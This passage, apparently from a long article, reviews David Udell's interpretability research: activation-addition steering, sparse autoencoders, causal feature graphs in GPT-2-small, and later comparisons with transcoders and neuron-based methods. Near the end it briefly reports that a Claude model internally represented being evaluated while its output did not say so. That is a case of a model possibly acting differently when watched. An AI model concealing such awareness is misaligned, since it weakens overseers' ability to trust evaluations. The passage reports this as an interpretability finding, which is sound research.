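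The idea of adding vectors wasn't new. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues had steered GPT-2 with vectors they optimised, gradually adjusting each one until the model produced the desired sentence. Kenneth Li and colleagues had independently used labelled examples to steer models toward truthful answers. ActAdd is faster to use because it needs only two prompts, and a user can often find a working pair in minutes.

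LessWrong readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Others found it hard to tell how the technique differed from an earlier method that adds and subtracts changes to a model's weights. The two do differ, because the earlier method requires training the model first, but the complaint that the post said too little about related research seems fair. The team later expanded that part.

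### What Udell did

The May post's credits list Udell as technical writer. He wrote and edited much of the text, generated and tabulated the sample outputs, drew the diagrams of the method, and wrote some of the code and a section on prediction markets. Turner had the idea and led the project, MacDiarmid produced the quantitative results, Thiergart worked on where in the prompt to add the vector, and Mini ran the computing infrastructure.

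Udell is the third of six authors on the first version of the paper. In the announcement, Turner credits Udell with the LessWrong post "which formed the basis for the paper", Gavin Leech with the technical writing, and MacDiarmid with the additional experiments.

His part in the maze study is less clear. LessWrong lists the March post among his own, which makes him a co-author there, but the paper is by Mini, Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma, Austin Meek, MacDiarmid and Turner. Neither its contribution notes nor its acknowledgements mention Udell. A follow-up post about the top-right vector thanks him for feedback. He most likely helped write the March post, as he did the next one.

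### How steering compares now

The wedding and anger vectors soon became test cases for sparse autoencoders. Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, trained them on GPT-2-XL at Google DeepMind. They broke the activations for "Anger" into features, each ideally standing for one concept. The most active feature was clearly about anger, but it made up only 16% of the total. Adding that feature alone produced more angry text than the original vector did, for the same amount of damage to the model. Their score counted angry words, so it missed some insults, such as "You are a child".

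The wedding vector was harder to improve. Conmy and Nanda picked out the features that looked relevant, but these made a much worse steering vector than the original. Some of the features that mattered were active on the negative prompt, and the researchers couldn't say why subtracting them helped so much. They got the best result by using the autoencoder to remove from the team's vector two features that represented only the spaces used for padding. So autoencoder features could improve on ActAdd, but choosing them by what they seemed to mean wasn't reliable.

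Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues made a tougher comparison in early 2025 with their benchmark AxBench, which tested whether two of Google's Gemma models could follow an instruction while bringing in a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt beat every steering method, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further, came second. Steering with the difference between average activations, which is closely related to ActAdd, did much worse than either. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive.

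This largely answers the question the wedding test left open. GPT-2-XL was bad at following instructions, so steering it was a gain. A modern model will usually write about weddings if asked, so steering is more useful to researchers who want to know what a direction inside a model does, or to anyone dealing with a model that doesn't follow instructions.

Other researchers have tried to improve the vectors. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that a single vector is too crude. Suppose a model's activations form one cloud of points for toxic text and another for harmless text. If the clouds have the same bell-curve shape, the smallest change that turns one into the other is to move every point by the difference between their averages. But real activations often form several clusters, and a shift that suits one may be wrong for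 another.

Their method finds the clusters in each cloud and matches them up. It then moves an activation $x$ by a weighted mix of the shifts between clusters,

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x)\,(b_j - a_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the centres of the clusters in the two clouds. The weights $w_{ij}(x)$ add up to one and favour the clusters nearest to $x$. In models with between 3 and 32 billion weights, Abdullaev and colleagues got better control than with a single vector, and they reduced toxicity without raising perplexity. The price is some of ActAdd's simplicity, since finding clusters takes many examples instead of two prompts.

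*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that adding a vector works when a concept lies along a straight line in the model's activations, but not every concept does. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Moving the activations in a straight line from Monday toward Thursday takes them through the inside of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any day.

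## Sparse autoencoders and the search for circuits

Activation addition turns a pair of prompts into an activation vector. In 2023 Udell tried to use it to make Meta's Llama-2 models, the largest he could get, answer more truthfully. He couldn't tell in advance which prompts would produce a vector that did this, so he had to add a vector, read the output and try again. He wanted the reverse map, from activations to concepts, so that he could see what a model represented at each layer. He recalls talking about this at a party in the Bay Area, where he learned about sparse autoencoders.

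### Superposition

Activations are hard to read one number at a time because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation in 2023 was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. The residual stream of Pythia 70M, a small open model, has only 512 entries, but the network can give each concept its own direction (a particular mix of all 512 entries) and let the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because any one passage of text involves few concepts, so two overlapping concepts seldom come up together.

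A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the simplest version Udell described, it multiplies the activations $x$ by a matrix $W$ with many more rows than $x$ has entries, sets negative results to zero, and uses the same matrix to rebuild the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\top} f.$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature. Training adjusts $W$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

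The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second, an L1 penalty, keeps most features switched off. Researchers want to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly. The L1 penalty pushes every active feature toward zero with the same force, so features that contribute little end up at exactly zero. If activations really are sums of a few concept directions, the autoencoder can keep both terms low by giving each concept its own feature.

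### Pythia and Llama

A MATS team under the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey had already got clean results on Pythia 70M. In his September 2023 post, Udell replicated their work with an autoencoder that expanded the 512 entries to 5,120 features. He collected the activations by running the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. This is far less text than researchers normally use, and only about 5% of the features were ever active.

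Udell interpreted each feature by listing the tokens that activated it most. The lists were clearest for the first two layers after the input and more garbled for later layers. He suspected that each layer needs its own level of sparsity.

He then moved on to Llama-2 7B, a model 100 times larger. About 20 active features at a time had worked for Pythia, but with that number, the marker that opens every text dominated Llama's autoencoders, so he raised it to about 60. One of the resulting features responded most to "vs", "differently", "compared" and "greater", and another responded to "I", "My" and "personally".

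The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner didn't find such lists very informative. He wanted snippets of text that people had labelled, for example as calm or upset, so that researchers could look for features that tracked the label. Udell agreed that better techniques would reveal more, but asked whether it wasn't obvious what those two features were doing. Steiner said it seemed obvious, but that this impression could easily be misleading. The first feature might detect only those particular words, or comparisons in general, or it might belong to a circuit that does something else, such as completing discussions of shopping lists.

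Steiner was right that a list of top tokens can't settle this, because it shows what activates a feature but not what effect the feature has. Udell's post had already proposed testing for that effect by removing features at one layer and seeing which features change at the next.

### Tracing "Copyright (C"

He reported the results in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* in July 2024. He placed a sparse autoencoder at each layer of the model, fixed a short text, and looked at how the model predicted the next token. He then removed features one at a time. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, removing it from the residual stream $x_l$ amounts to

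$$x_l \leftarrow x_l - f_i v_i.$$

This leaves in place whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Udell recorded how much each feature at the next layer changed, kept the largest effects, and drew them as arrows from feature to feature.

His main example was the text "Copyright (C", after which GPT-2-small gives a closing parenthesis a probability of 82.3%. He found four separate paths through the layers, and each seemed to keep a single meaning throughout. One was about being inside parentheses, two were about words beginning with C, and one was about acronyms. None reached back to the model's input layer, and Udell suspected that attention, which moves information between tokens, had introduced them. He concluded that the residual stream works like a scratchpad for the model's current guesses about the next token.

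To test these interpretations, he removed each path while the model processed a different text in which the same idea should matter. As a control, he removed an equal number of features from the same layers, always choosing feature 0. The table shows the change in the probability of the model's top guess, in percentage points.

| Path | Text | Top guess | Path removed | Control removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
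| Parentheses | "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with" | ")", 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first path | "According to a new report from C" | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second path | the same | "NET", 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "Foreign Direct Investment (F" | "DI", 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The parentheses and acronym paths pass easily. Lisp, a programming language, wraps its expressions in parentheses. Without the parentheses path, the model's probability of closing a parenthesis falls to about zero, and its probability of opening another rises by 32.6 percentage points, as though none were already open.

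The C-word paths do much worse, because removing arbitrary features stops the model from writing "CNET" just as well. The other completions give some support to the first path. Removing it cuts "iti", as in "Citi", by 10.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the control, and the model shifts to full stops and commas, as if "C" were already a whole word. Removing the control features mostly shifts it to other ways of continuing the C. But removing the second path cuts "iti" by 4.9 points, less than the control's 6.2, and makes several other C-words more likely.

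The controls are also weak. Removing a feature that is already at zero has no effect, so a fair control would remove features about as active as those in the path, preferably many random sets of them.

Two further checks disappointed Udell. When he removed every feature except those in a path, the model's output became nonsense, so he concluded that the strongest version of his hypothesis, that the paths are complete circuits, must be false. He also removed the paths while the model read hundreds of random snippets from the web. He had hoped this would have no effect where a path was irrelevant, but he found what looked like random noise. A commenter suggested that features overlap so much that almost everything depends slightly on everything else, in which case a safety method that removed many circuits might damage the model. Udell wrote in 2025 that the validation results do become cleaner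 with more data, though he gave no figures.

### Gradients instead of removals

Removing features individually is slow because each one needs its own run of the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues instead estimated the effects from derivatives, which a computer can calculate for many features at once. Udell's SPAR team replicated their algorithm on GPT-2-small.

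Let $L$ be the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The importance of feature $i$ is

$$n_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i},$$

and a feature with a negative value helped the prediction. The edge from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ measures how much $i$ affected the loss by changing $j$:

$$e_{i \to j} = f_i\,\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j}.$$

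These estimates are accurate if effects grow in proportion to the feature's activation. Udell had checked this for one pair of features in 2024 and found a nearly linear relationship with a single jump.

The edges also need correcting for effects that would otherwise count twice. Suppose feature $A$ affects $C$ directly through the residual stream and indirectly through $B$. The derivative of $C$ with respect to $A$ includes both routes, but the graph already shows the indirect one as two edges, $A \to B$ and $B \to C$. The direct edge should therefore be

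$$e_{A \to C} = f_A\left(\frac{\partial f_C}{\partial f_A} - \sum_B \frac{\partial f_C}{\partial f_B}\,\frac{\partial f_B}{\partial f_A}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_C}.$$

GPT-2 needs more correction than this. Each of its layers runs attention and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An effect that crosses the whole layer can go through attention, the MLP, or both, so there are three indirect routes to subtract.

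### Five prompts

Anthropic had declared interpretability "an engineering problem", but Udell couldn't turn the published circuit diagrams into anything like pseudocode. He wanted the project either to explain one ordinary prediction completely or to show that autoencoder circuits couldn't do it.

As a first check, the team ran the new method on "Copyright (C", and it found one of the C-word paths from 2024. They then looked at the most important feature at the end of the model for five prompts.

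| Prompt | Model's top guess | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of Michaels |
| "Make America Great" | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello", 9% | Computer code |

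Udell counted only the first and fourth as correct. The second is arguably half right, since the feature narrows the options to suitable surnames without picking out Jordan. He argued that the earlier steps in a circuit can't explain the output if the last step doesn't.

The team also learned little from tracing the two successes back to earlier features. For each, it looked at the most influential feature in each of the three sublayers before the final feature. Two of the three had no clear meaning, and the third promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones were the same in both cases. Because they contributed to both a closing parenthesis and a line from *Hamlet*, they explain little about why the model chose either.

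Udell still thought that individual paths made sense and that anyone could find a suggestive feature somewhere in the graph. But he had wanted to find the reasons behind the prediction, and by that standard the result was negative.

Marks and colleagues had more success partly because their task was easier. They studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to subjects, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Comparing the two sentences cancels out whatever they share, which Udell couldn't do with single prompts. Fewer than 100 nodes, including some for the autoencoders' errors, accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the 86-node circuit that they explained in words accounted for only 21% of the performance.

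They also found that the plain derivative underestimates effects in the earliest parts of the model, so they averaged derivatives over ten steps. Udell's post gives the plain derivative, which may have made the early parts of his graphs less accurate, though it wouldn't explain why the final features missed.

Their features were useful even without a full explanation. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They read through the 67 features in its circuit and removed 55 that looked irrelevant to telling the professions apart. Accuracy on the group that the classifier handled worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

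### Whether circuits have to cross layers

Udell thought the failure occurred because each autoencoder approximates only one place in the network, and such local approximations can't be combined into a full explanation. He argued that researchers needed approximations that span layers, citing as evidence that Anthropic had successfully used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to find out how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers.

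An autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for the calculation itself. In the cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

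$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the features at layer $\ell'$.

One of their examples resembles Udell's acronym path. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model writes "DAG". Their graph runs from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for writing each word's first letter, to a feature for writing "DAG". Udell's graphs lacked this kind of upstream explanation.

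But besides crossing layers, Anthropic's method differs from his in using transcoders instead of autoencoders, having up to 30 million features, and grouping similar features by hand. The switch to transcoders may matter most. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had pointed out in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* that an autoencoder feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP is complicated. Using transcoders that each covered a single layer, they still learned something new about how GPT-2-small compares numbers. Ameisen and colleagues got better results by crossing layers, but they write that single-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can "still produce useful insights".

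Their method doesn't explain everything either. When they replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLPs with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. Their graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the research, only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. At that rate, five prompts would yield about one good explanation, so Udell's small sample could have produced poor results even with Anthropic's tools.

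Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has since tested cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2-small, the model Udell used, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. Michael Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out in 2023 how the model does this. Udell seems to have overlooked their work when he wrote that researchers had concretely explained only one natural behaviour, picking the right name in sentences about two people.

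Goodfire found relevant features, including several that favour large numbers, but its results were less clean than Hanna's. The highest-ranked feature for one answer promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, and another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. These results are better than Udell's graphs but still some way from pseudocode, and they rest on features chosen from a single prompt.

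Crossing layers can even hide the steps that Udell wanted to see. A group of researchers built a toy network that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

in two steps, where XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly but went straight from the inputs to the answer, with no active features at the second step. A single-layer transcoder found both steps. The shortcut arises because a feature that is already active can write to later layers at little extra cost in the training penalty. The same researchers found signs of it in real models, including GPT-2-small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones.

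Udell's result is good evidence that ready-made autoencoders do not explain every prediction, but much weaker evidence about why. He used five prompts and one small model, and did not compare local and cross-layer methods under the same conditions.

### Where circuit research stands

Circuit tracing is now easier to try. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announces open cross-layer transcoders for Llama and Gemma models, and shared software. But two of the largest groups in the field have moved away from trying to fully explain networks. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It chose to work directly on safety problems and judge its methods by whether they help.

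Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the need for quicker results has grown. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Developers also need to investigate why their models have misbehaved.

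One tool from this newer work comes close to Udell's reverse map. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions cover what an activation contains but not how the model computed it, so they fit what Udell wanted in 2023 better than what he wanted in 2025. The training also doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

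Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders were needed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that the field misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output and finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

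These results bear on Udell's conclusion. Each neuron belongs to a single layer, so if researchers can build readable circuits out of neurons, explanations don't need approximations that cross layers. In that case, his graphs probably failed because of the autoencoders. Nobody has yet rerun his five prompts using neurons. The neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied also have a newer design than GPT-2's, so the results could be different for his model.
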